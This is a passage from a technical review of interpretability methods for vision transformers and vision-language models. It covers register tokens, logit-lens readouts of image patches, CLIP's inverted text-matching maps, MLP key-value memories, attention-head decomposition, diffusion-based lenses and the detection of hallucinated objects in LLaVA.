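In some large models, certain patches appear to stop describing their own squares. Darcet and colleagues identified these patches in 2023 by their unusually high *norm*, the length of the state vector. According to the summary in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), very large models trained with DINOv2's method store global information about the image in patches whose own content is redundant. A square of plain sky is a natural candidate, because its neighbours contain nearly the same information, so the model loses little by overwriting it.

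To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added *register tokens*, extra tokens that join the sequence in the same way as the class token. The model can then store global information in these tokens instead of in patch tokens.

High-norm patches could make the logit lens's results misleading in two ways. If the researcher leaves out the final normalisation, a very long vector produces very large logits, and a heat map shows a bright spot on an empty part of the image. Normalisation removes most of this effect, but it doesn't remove the information stored in the patch. If that information includes the image's class, a patch that shows only sky will decode to "goldfinch" because there is a goldfinch elsewhere in the photograph.

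*The Explainability Illusion* provides direct measurements of how registers affect class readouts. It compares four sizes of DINOv2, each trained with and without registers, by the share of images in which the object scores higher on the true class:

| DINOv2 model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| S/14 | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| B/14 | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| L/14 | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| g/14 | 75.6% | 96.8% |

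Because DINOv2's classifier takes both the class token and the average of the patches as input, the study put each patch in the class token's place and kept the average fixed. The fixed average adds the same amount to every patch's logit, so it can't change which group scores higher. A new head trained on the class token alone gave similar figures for all eight models.

Registers helped a great deal in the largest model, made little difference in the two smallest and did harm in L/14. *The Explainability Illusion* concludes that registers don't determine which kind of map a model gives. Each size has only one pair of models, so part of each difference may also come from chance in training, since the small artificial models' maps changed with the random seed.

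The kind of object can also matter. In the last layer of L/14 without registers, images of animals gave no clear pattern, while images of other things gave upright maps. One layer earlier, the animal maps were inverted.

These measurements don't show what high-norm patches decode to, because a few unusual patches hardly affect an average over the whole background. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published class readouts for those patches separately. A simple experiment would be to select the high-norm patches and count how often they decode to the image's label, the model's prediction or something unrelated.

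In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are only a symptom. They score each patch by its cosine similarity with the class token and check whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside a box around the object. Patches that resemble the class token should tend to get logits similar to its own, though the score is not itself a class readout. Adding registers to a ViT removed the high norms, but the top patch was in the box for 41.5% of images with registers and 42.7% without. In a ResNet, where the average of the patches stands in for the class token, the figure was 68.4%.

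A patch chosen at random would also fall inside the box fairly often, depending on the box's size, so the comparison with the ResNet is more informative than the percentages alone. The result doesn't contradict the 98.4% that *The Explainability Illusion* found for ViT-B/16, because a background patch can have the highest score even when the object's patches score higher on average.

Shi and colleagues also masked patches in the input image. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, didn't reduce the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 and could even improve it slightly. Masking 70%, starting with the least similar, lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. They infer that information about the object has spread into the background, where the model uses irrelevant patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. The test shows that the model doesn't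 need the pixels in the patches most similar to the class token. The model may still use what those patches come to hold in later layers, because it may store the same information elsewhere when they are masked.

If attention spreads the information, limiting attention should help. Shi and colleagues replaced global attention in every layer of a small ViT with attention inside small windows. The share of images whose top patch fell inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. LookHere also limits attention, but its accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because four of its heads can still attend to every patch.

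More recent work adds registers without retraining. Shi and colleagues describe a method that shifts the outlier activations into an untrained extra token as the model runs, but they object that moving the information out of the patches doesn't fully repair the weaknesses in other tasks. There is no evidence that anyone has tested the method with class readouts.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* splits what the class token receives from an attention layer into a sum over the patches and a sum over the registers. Registers have no position in the image, so a patch map also can't show what the class token receives through them, even if every patch's label is correct.

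Another doubt about all these maps is that they apply the class token's head to patches, which are quite unlike the vectors it was trained on. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between class tokens and patches at several points in each block, averaged over 1,000 images. The normalisation before attention brought it close to zero, so the model does distinguish the two kinds of token, even though it processes both with the same weights. This complicates the conjecture about why patches line up with the class head, which assumes that attention updates both kinds of token in much the same way. Patch readouts could still be meaningful, because two vectors can have almost no overall similarity and still share the direction for "goldfinch".

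### Matching CLIP's patches with text

With CLIP, the labels can be any phrases the researcher chooses. The readout passes a patch's vector through the projection that CLIP normally applies to the class token, then takes the cosine similarity with the text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfinch". Repeating this for several phrases and labeling each patch with the best match should segment the image without training on segmented examples.

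On unaltered models, the maps are usually inverted, with the background matching the correct text better than the object does. *The Explainability Illusion* found that the object's patches matched better in only 2.0% of images for CLIP-B/16, 2.3% for CLIP-B/32 and 4.3% for CLIP-L/14. Across 29 open reproductions of CLIP, the figure ranged from 2.0% to 13.8%. More training generally made the inversion stronger. A B/16 model trained on 3 billion samples from a set of 80 million image-text pairs scored 13.8%, and one trained on 34 billion samples from a set of 2 billion pairs scored 2.2%.

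CLIP's loss makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image, but this competition can't be the whole explanation for the low figure. *The Explainability Illusion* trained a B/32 model with the loss from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that judges each pair of image and caption separately, and the figure rose to 22.5%, still far below half.

Researchers have developed methods to get usable segmentations despite this problem. According to Shi and colleagues, MaskCLIP was the first method to segment images by matching CLIP's features with text. Later studies found that CLIP's vision transformers did worse at such tasks than its ResNets, despite being better classifiers. In 2023, Li and colleagues noticed the inverted maps and attributed them to attention between regions with different meanings, which makes the attention layer an obvious place to intervene. Many of the methods that followed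 MaskCLIP alter the last attention layer, while others add training or edit activations as the model runs.

*The Explainability Illusion* objects to calling this a repair. CLIP's training loss compares only the class token with text, so nothing requires a patch to match the words for what it shows, and an inverted map doesn't mean that the model is defective. The altered model gives a better segmentation, but its patches hold states that the original model never computes. The success of these methods shows that information about location can be decoded from CLIP, but not that the unaltered readout describes each patch.

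The last attention layer also can't be the only source of the inversion, because the 2.0% for CLIP-B/16 comes from the states that *enter* the last block. After that block, the figure is 14.3%, which is still inverted but less so, and the other two CLIP models show the same change. A patch's local content may reach the last block in a form that the projection can't decode, and the block's own matrices may convert it into one that the projection can. Changing which patches attend to one another would then keep this conversion while reducing the mixing between patches. Researchers could test this by applying only those matrices to each patch, with no attention between patches, and checking whether the inversion disappears.

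## Reading the contributions of single layers, heads and weights

Researchers can also apply the class head to what a single layer or attention head adds to the residual stream. If the class token ranks "goldfinch" first, these readings show which layers and attention heads contributed to that ranking.

Let $u_j$ be the separate additions to the class token's stream, including its starting vector, so that the final state $x^{L}$ is their sum. With $E_k$ as the class head's row for class $k$ and $c_k$ as that class's bias, the model's logit is

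$$\mathrm{logit}_k=\sum_j\frac{1}{\sigma(x^{L})}\,E_k\big(\gamma\odot(u_j-\mu(u_j))\big)+E_k\beta+c_k$$

Subtracting the mean doesn't interfere with the split, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If we treat $\sigma(x^{L})$ as a constant, as before, the contributions add up exactly to the logit for that image. But removing an addition would also change $\sigma$, so the logit wouldn't fall by exactly that addition's contribution.

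An addition's share of this sum is its *direct contribution*, which excludes any effect it has through later layers. Suppose a head in block 9 adds 0.5 to the "goldfinch" logit. The head also adds a direction that affects no logit directly but causes an MLP layer in block 11 to add 3 to "goldfinch". The head's direct contribution is 0.5 and the MLP layer's is 3, but removing the head would lower the logit by about 3.5.

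In a class-token model, whatever a layer adds to a patch reaches the output through a later attention head, so it appears in the sum as part of that head's contribution.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer's output is itself a sum, so it splits further. Leaving out biases,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a column of the layer's first matrix, $v_i$ is the matching row of its second matrix and $f$ is the non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call $k_i$ a *key* and $v_i$ a *value*. The dot product with the key measures how strongly a pattern is present in the input, and the resulting coefficient sets how much of the value the layer adds to the stream. Keys and values are fixed once training ends, and only the coefficients depend on the input.

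They studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, an annotator read the 25 pieces of training text that gave the highest coefficients and found at least one recurring pattern. In lower layers, the texts often just ended in the same word, while in upper layers they were more likely to share a topic. One key in the top layer responds to text about television shows, such as "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's". Vilas and colleagues say the matching value promotes words like "episode" and "season", although the published example covers only the key and its texts.

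A value has as many entries as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can turn it into a ranking of words. In layer 15, for example, one value ranks "part" first, and "part" is the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that most activate its key. But in layers 1 to 10, a value's top word almost never matched the next word in its key's top text. The match rate rose only to about 3.5% in the upper layers, still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may not use the same coordinates as the output, which is again the problem of representational drift.

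In a follow-up study, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for general concepts in the values instead of a correct next word. If $e_w$ is the output vector for word $w$, a value with coefficient $m_i$ multiplies that word's probability, before rescaling, by

$$\exp\left(m_i\; e_w\cdot v_i\right)$$

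With a coefficient of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, the factor is $e^{1}\approx 2.7$. Ranking the words by dot product gives the same order for every input, so a value can be read without running the model.

Annotators looked for patterns in the 30 top-ranked words of each value. For example, one value in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Excluding patterns made up only of common function words or punctuation, the annotators assigned 36.7% of the top words to a concept in GPT-2 and 55.1% in the Wikipedia model. For random vectors with similar statistics, they assigned 16% and 22.7% respectively, so people find some patterns in almost any list of words.

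The outputs of whole MLP layers were much harder to read, at 11.8% and 19.7%, below even the random vectors. In the earlier study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. This helps explain the low figures. Projecting a whole layer's output is valid arithmetic, but the output combines so many values that the result can be unreadable even when the separate values are readable.

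Some values also affect the output in the way their readouts suggest. Increasing the weights of just ten of them in GPT-2 almost halved the toxicity of its text. The key-value account is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it favourably with a method that requires training an extra network.

### Value vectors in an image classifier

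A vision transformer's MLP layers have the same form, so Vilas and colleagues multiplied their values by the class head. MLP layer 11 of ViT-B/32, the last but one, produced these lists:

| Value | Classes it promotes most |
|---|---|
| 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| 8 | arctic fox, brown bear, wombat, American black bear, wild boar |
| 33 | strawberry, pineapple, tray, banana |
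| 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |

The groups don't follow a single rule. The spiders look alike, while a racket and a ping-pong ball look different but often appear in the same photographs. "Tray" might be grouped with the fruit for the same reason. A value in one MLP layer of ViT-B/16 promotes guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran, and it is hard to explain the catamaran by either appearance or co-occurrence.

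These examples are hand-picked from a layer with 3,072 values, and the paper doesn't report how many are this coherent. A random direction might also produce related classes, because similar classes probably have similar rows in the class head. If the rows for all the spiders point in nearly the same direction, any vector that gives one spider a high score will give the others high scores too. The language-model study measured this effect by giving annotators random vectors, and the same control would be easy to run on ViT-B/32.

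Keys are harder to interpret in an image model because patches and classes don't share a space, so a key that detects stripes or a curved edge has no matching class name. Vilas and colleagues therefore left the keys to future work. Geva and colleagues' approach for text would still apply, since a researcher could collect the image patches that most activate a key and look for what they have in common.

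### Strong MLP updates and widespread attention updates

To go beyond examples, Vilas and colleagues scaled all the values and class rows to length 1 and found, for each class, the value in a layer closest to it in direction. They call this similarity the *class-value agreement score*. They also treated each attention layer as a set of keys and values, whose coefficients depend on attention to other tokens as well as on the current token. In the deeper blocks, both attention and MLP layers scored well above those of a model with random weights, and the MLP layers reached higher peak scores than the attention layers.

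An MLP layer in ViT-B/32 has four times as many values as an attention layer (3,072 against 768), so it has more chances to contain a close match. But this should have only a small effect, because with random vectors of 768 numbers, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 among 3,072 candidates and 0.11 among 768.

These scores describe the weights, and a model might rarely use a value that matches a class well. The *key-value agreement rate* therefore measures what happens on real images. For each token, Vilas and colleagues took the five keys with the highest coefficients and checked whether the correct class was among the top five for the corresponding values. In MLP layers, the rate peaked in the next-to-last blocks. In attention layers, it was higher than in MLP layers in the early blocks, peaked in the last blocks and generally reached a higher maximum. Vilas and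 colleagues conclude that MLP layers make strong class updates late in the model, while attention layers make weaker ones that start earlier and reach more tokens.

Another of their measures, the *class similarity change rate*, is the share of tokens for which the correct class's logit is higher in a layer's output than in its input. For MLP layers, it was below chance except near the end of the network. This is doubtful evidence that most MLP layers work against the correct class, because "output" in the formula as written means only what the layer adds, not the updated stream. If the stream gives "goldfinch" a logit of 10 and the layer adds 3, the logit rises to 13, but the measure compares 3 with 10 and records no increase. A low rate could therefore just mean that the addition is small compared with what the stream already holds.

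The late MLP layers also depend more on single values than the language model's layers did. In 50% to 70% of cases, the top class of a next-to-last MLP layer matched the top class of one of its five most active values. In attention layers, more than 70% of the outputs matched none of the five most active values, except in the CIFAR-100 model. Late MLP layers are therefore a good place to read values one at a time.

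In every model except the one with global average pooling, the agreement rate in the next-to-last MLP layers was higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Vilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism matters to performance, but the difference would also appear if these layers merely responded to a class that earlier layers had already identified. Removing the matching values and measuring the drop in accuracy would test the mechanism's role more directly.

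When MLP layer 11 adds the "racket" value to the class token, the addition contributes directly to the logits. Most of these updates occur in patches, however, and the class token can receive a value added to a patch only through the attention heads of block 12, whose matrices may change its direction. The class names are therefore a less certain guide to the value's effect when it is added to a patch.

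The model with global average pooling is the exception on most of these measures. Few of its values matched a class, it made little use of the key-value mechanism, and its MLP layers influenced the stream most in the last block instead of the second-to-last. Vilas and colleagues suggest that it may spread each class over many values. That would be enough for a model that averages its patches, because no single patch or value has to identify the class. So a lack of readable values doesn't show that a model's MLP layers are unimportant.

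### Describing CLIP's attention heads in text

ImageNet's class list can't describe a head that detects a colour, a shape or a number of objects, but with CLIP any phrase can serve as a label. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses such phrases to describe the separate contributions to CLIP's image vector.

CLIP's image vector is the final class token multiplied by a projection matrix $P$. An attention head's addition to the class token is a weighted sum over all the tokens it attends to, so the whole vector splits by layer, head and token:

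$$\text{image vector}=P x^{0}+\sum_{l}P m^{l}+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{l-1})$$

Here $x^0$ is the class token's starting vector and $m^l$ is what the MLP layer of block $l$ adds to it. For head $h$ in block $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on token $i$, and $W^{l,h}$ combines the head's matrices. Gandelsman and colleagues build the scale of the final normalisation into $P$ and divide the normalisation's constant part equally among the attention terms. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing it over layers and heads gives the contribution of one token position.

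They first tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measuring how well the model still classified those images. They used three open versions of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP layers at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well caused a large drop in accuracy.

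The test changes only what CLIP's MLP layers and early blocks pass directly to the output, so it doesn't show that CLIP hardly needs them. They still run normally, and the last four attention layers still receive everything they have written into the patches. The result is therefore compatible with the strong MLP updates in ViT-B/32, many of which also have to reach the class token through attention.

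To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called *TextSpan*. It starts with the head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, which they generated with ChatGPT. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the dot product of every description's text vector with the head's contribution to every image.
2. Choose the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
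3. Remove that description's direction from all the head's contributions and from all the remaining descriptions.

Variation matters because a description that scores equally high on every image doesn't help identify what the head distinguishes. The removal step stops near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, and the descriptions are "red" at $(1,0)$, "crimson" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "round" at $(0,1)$. Their variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so "red" comes first. Removing that direction reduces "crimson" to $(0,0.6)$ and its variance to 0.36, so "round" comes second.

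In ViT-L/14, the last four attention layers have 64 heads in total, and some have a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads respond to colours, single letters or the number of objects. To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that lies along the 60 descriptions chosen for that head, and replaced everything else in the image vector with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the original model. At every list length they tried, descriptions from ChatGPT preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions.

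That test supports the full set of 60 descriptions, but the name given to a head usually comes from the first few. Many heads have no obvious theme. The descriptions for one include dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the pool may lack the right description or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with others. They also added descriptions of patterns they had noticed in early results, such as colours. This makes a colour head easier to recognise than a head for some property nobody thought of.

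Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict what a head does. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models often misclassify the bird when it doesn't match the background. The researchers selected the heads whose labels concerned places and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

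| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads worked best in all three models, so the labels picked out heads that carry information about the background. In ViT-L/14, however, removing randomly chosen heads could also gain ten of the 25 points if the choice was lucky. The gain in the largest model was small, perhaps because location information also reaches its output through other heads, or because the descriptions fit its heads less well.

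Grouping the contributions by position gives a heat map for any phrase, and these maps segmented objects better than the older explanation methods in the comparison. Applying $P$ to each patch's own state usually gives inverted maps, where CLIP's patches match the right text less well on the object than on the background. The contribution maps may avoid this because $c_{i,l,h}$ first passes through the head's matrices, which may convert information that $P$ alone would not pick up.

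### Encoders that were not trained with text

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, and many don't have CLIP's simple structure. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to five of them: DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. The paper's program starts from the final image vector and works backwards through the model's calculations, splitting every sum into its terms and stopping at non-linear steps. This yields the direct contribution $c_i$ of each attention head and MLP layer without a new derivation for each architecture.

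The contributions still have to be translated into CLIP's space before text can describe them. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained one linear map $f_i$ per component to minimise the average over images of

$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\;z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)$$

where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. They added a penalty that pushes each map towards a pure rotation or reflection. Such a map preserves lengths, so if a head's output varies more with shape than with texture, the translated output does too.

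The training target applies only to the sum, so one component's translation can be wrong as long as another's makes up for it. DeiT's translations can be checked because its own class head can also describe its components. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with ImageNet's class names on both the original and the translated contributions and compared the top ten classes for each component. On average, 18.5% of the classes matched, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with a single map for all components. Some mismatches were between similar classes, but a component's translated label is clearly less trustworthy than one from the model's own output matrix.

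Direct effects also aren't concentrated in the last few layers of every model. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced layers' contributions with averages, starting from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy after a few layers. The accuracy of the models trained on ImageNet fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been replaced, and MaxViT's accuracy hardly changed when its last four layers were replaced. Several layers in these models supply much the same evidence, so a layer may contribute even if removing it has little effect.

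Roles were similarly spread out, with many components responding to the same property. Some components in Swin and MaxViT responded strongly only in combination. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore scored every component on every property instead of giving each one a single label. Averaging out the contributions of the ten components most specific to location improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models they tested, for example from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP.

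They also used the scores to search for images by one property at a time. For an image of a leopard-print handbag, searching with the pattern components returned leopards, while searching with the fabric components returned other glossy bags. The search compares vectors in the model's own space and uses the translation only to select components, so the specialisation isn't an artefact of CLIP's text.

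Heads can also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies the approach to ResNet-based versions of CLIP, which have a single attention layer at the end. The few heads in that layer have to cover everything the model has learned, so each one encodes several concepts. The study splits each head's contribution by the neurons that feed into it, and the contribution of each neuron-head pair still lies in CLIP's joint image-text space.

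### Turning states and contributions into pictures

Reading a hidden state with an image generator avoids the fixed pool of descriptions that a text readout has to choose from. The *Diffusion Lens* (Toker et al., 2024) is a logit lens that replaces the output matrix with a diffusion model. It applies a text encoder's final normalisation to a middle-layer state and gives the resulting vector to the diffusion model, which uses it to guide each step of turning random noise into a picture.

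*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the same method to an image encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 blocks with 16 heads each. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 accepts this encoder's output vectors without extra training. The pictures began to resemble the input image at around layer 30, whereas those from the text encoders that Toker and colleagues studied were meaningful from the start. The paper attributes the difference to the nature of images and text. As with the logit lens, though, a bad picture from layer 20 may also mean that the state holds the information in a form the generator can't use.

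For single heads, the Diffusion Lens mostly failed. A head near the end produced something like a snake for a photograph of one, but many others gave pictures that looked like one another and unlike the input. The *Diffusion Steering Lens* is the study's solution. It runs the encoder once on the image and once on random noise. Let $h$ be the head's output on the image and $h_*$ its output on the noise. In the noise run, the method replaces $h_*$ with

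$$h_*+\alpha\,(h-h_*)$$

where $\alpha$ is 100. It then holds the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers at the values they had on plain noise, so that none of them can respond to the change. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final state is

$$x_*^{L}+\alpha\,(h-h_*)$$

where $x_*^{L}$ is the final state for plain noise. The generator therefore receives the head's direct contribution, greatly enlarged and with no indirect effects. Values of $\alpha$ above 10 gave stable pictures, while low values gave noisy ones.

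The subtraction may be as important as the enlargement. If part of a head's output is the same for every input, that part could dominate the plain Diffusion Lens and make the pictures look alike. Subtracting $h_*$ removes it. Enlarging the difference then makes the vector about as long as the generator's usual input, or longer, and the final normalisation corrects the length. The study doesn't test these two steps separately.

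The study tests whether the pictures identify heads that matter. In the first experiment, the researchers removed one head at a time and measured how far the encoder's output moved from the original. Heads whose steered pictures resembled the input tended to have larger effects, and the relationship was weaker for the plain Diffusion Lens. Some heads with very similar pictures had almost no effect when removed. The researchers suggest that later components compensated for the loss.

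In the second experiment, the researchers placed a new object, such as a flower, over each photograph. They used LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, to judge whether the new object was the main subject of each head's picture. They then removed the heads with a "yes", from the last layer to the first, and the encoder's output moved back towards its output for the original photograph. It moved less when they removed the same number of "no" heads at random from each layer, a test they repeated 50 times. Removing the "yes" heads worked nearly as well as selecting heads by measuring the effect of removing them, which the researchers treat as the best achievable result.

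Both experiments used just eight ImageNet photographs and one encoder. They tested only whether the pictures help find heads that carry information about an object. A head could pass both tests even if much of the detail in its picture came from the generator, which has learned to produce complete, plausible scenes. For instance, if a head contributes only "striped", the generator may draw a whole zebra. According to the study, the generator can introduce such artefacts, and multiplying a contribution by 100 may change what it represents.

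## Reading image tokens as words inside vision-language models

In a vision-language model, researchers can apply the original logit lens to images, using the language model's whole vocabulary instead of a class head or a prepared list of phrases.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens to visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model. LLaVA divides an image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches and uses a CLIP encoder and a small MLP to turn each patch into a visual token. After any layer of the language model, a researcher can multiply a visual token's state by the unembedding matrix and list the words with the highest logits. For example, the top word for a patch on a cat's ear might be "cat". Reading all 33 layers produces $576 \times 33 = 19{,}008$ lists for a single image.

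Training never specifies a next word for visual tokens. Whatever the last block adds to a visual token can't affect the output, so it gets no training signal, as with the final patches of a class-token vision transformer. In earlier layers, visual tokens affect the output only through the text tokens that later attend to them.

Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked at all under these conditions. A likely reason is that the language model's layers learned from text to turn each state into a prediction of the next word, and they apply the same weights to visual tokens.

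Token order also limits what a readout can show. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the causal mask stops visual tokens from attending to a question that comes after them. For a given image, LLaVA therefore produces the same 19,008 lists whether the question is "What colour is the car?" or "Is there a dog?", so the lists can't be early versions of the answer. A visual token may still hold information from anywhere in the image, because the image encoder has no such mask.

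### Where the names of objects appear

Neo and colleagues read the visual tokens of 170 photographs, each with a large labelled object. For each photograph, they chose the layer where the most object patches had the object's name as their top word. On average, this was layer 25.7 of 33, where 23.7% of the object's patches had its name as their top word. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the average share was only 6.5%, and the average layer was 25.1 of 29.

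Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures, but counting only the object's exact name as a match lowers them. For example, some patches on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" (presumably "diamond") and "cross", and patches on a child's face decoded to "look" and "gaz" (as in "gaze"). These words don't count as matches, even though they describe the patches more precisely than the object's name does.

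To find out which visual tokens the model needs, Neo and colleagues replaced some of them with an average visual token before they entered the language model. They used 4,318 images with small objects, and kept only images in which LLaVA recognised the object normally but not when noise covered it. They then asked LLaVA for a description and asked it a yes/no question about the object. For a separate set of 100 images, they asked open questions, such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the share of correct responses that became wrong.

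| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Most important by a gradient method | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

Information about the object is therefore mostly in the tokens near it, though some is in adjacent patches. Replacing the unusually long vectors, which store global information in some vision transformers, made little difference. Because the experiment replaced whole tokens before the language model had processed them, it shows that the model needs something in those tokens, but not whether it needs the part that later decodes to "cat".

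In another test on the open questions, Neo and colleagues left the tokens intact but stopped the last text position, which produces the answer, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Performance fell to 82% of the original when they blocked this attention in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when they blocked it in all layers. Replacing the same tokens had made 86.7% of the answers wrong, so much of the information must reach the answer through other tokens.

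*What's in the Image?* (2024) identifies one such route, through the question's tokens. When generated words were blocked from attending to the image tokens, the model still wrote descriptive responses, using only the image information already in the question's tokens. A word that becomes readable at an image position in a late layer may therefore appear after the information needed for the response has moved to the question's tokens.

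Neo and colleagues also found a readout that the model apparently doesn't use. In a picture of several apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that may refer to the apple count. When the researchers replaced those tokens, the model's description didn't change and the numbers still appeared in the readout. The language model must have computed them from other tokens, and they may be a side effect of its processing.

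### Detecting and removing hallucinated objects

A vision-language model sometimes mentions objects that aren't in the image, an error known as *hallucination*. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used vocabulary readouts to detect these objects. They define the model's *internal confidence* in an object $o$ as the highest probability that its word reaches at any visual token $i$ in any layer $l$:

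$$c_o=\max_{l,\,i}\;\mathrm{softmax}\left(x_i^{l}W_U\right)_o$$

If "fork" reaches a probability of 0.6 at one patch in one layer and stays near zero everywhere else, its internal confidence is 0.6.

They had LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP describe 5,000 images, then tried to separate the real objects in the captions from the hallucinated ones. The baseline was the probability the model gave the object's word when writing it. Internal confidence improved mean average precision, which measures how well a score ranks real objects above hallucinated ones, by 22.45% in LLaVA and 47.17% in InstructBLIP. The visual tokens therefore contained evidence about which objects were real that the output probabilities did not fully reflect.

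The equation omits the final normalisation. If the code also omits it, longer vectors give more confident probabilities, so internal confidence partly measures vector length.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to remove hallucinated objects by editing the visual tokens. Their method, *ProjectAway*, takes a vector $t$ for the object, which is the language model's own state for the object's word at some layer. Wherever a visual token has a positive dot product with $t$, the method changes it to

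$$x_i-\alpha\,\frac{x_i\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^{2}}\,t$$

With $\alpha=1$, the edit removes the component along $t$. The LLaVA edit at layer 19 used $\alpha=3.5$, which turns a component of 2 into −5 and so pushes the state away from the object instead of just erasing the object.

When Jiang and colleagues edited out one object at a time, 86.0% of hallucinated objects disappeared from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of real ones did. They conclude that hallucinated objects are weaker in the visual tokens than real ones. The result also shows that the edited component isn't the model's only source of information about real objects. The rest may lie along other directions, or it may have reached the question's tokens before layer 19.

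Combining detection with editing reduced the number of hallucinated objects in 500 captions from 583 with standard text generation to 444 in LLaVA (23.8%), and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%). The improvement was smaller over OPERA, an earlier method that penalises certain attention patterns, which produced 462 hallucinated objects in LLaVA and 472 in InstructBLIP.

The probabilities can also locate an object. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA name the main object in an image, then mapped that word's probability across the patches. The maps reached a mean IoU of 54.3%, against 39.3% for LLaVA's attention maps and 53.6% for Gandelsman and colleagues' contribution maps from the image encoder alone. Mapping a known word is easier than giving each patch the right top word.

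### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

The logit lens extracts little from visual tokens in early layers. Krojer and colleagues argue that the fault lies in comparing every layer's states with the output matrix, which has just one fixed vector for each word piece. Their method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in the middle of sentences instead:

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and store the states of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 states per vocabulary item.
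2. Compute the cosine similarity between a visual token's state and every stored state, whichever layer it comes from.
3. Return the closest words, together with their sentences.

A patch on a building, for example, matches "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories". The same word would have a different hidden state in a sentence about fairy tales, but the output matrix has only one entry for both meanings.

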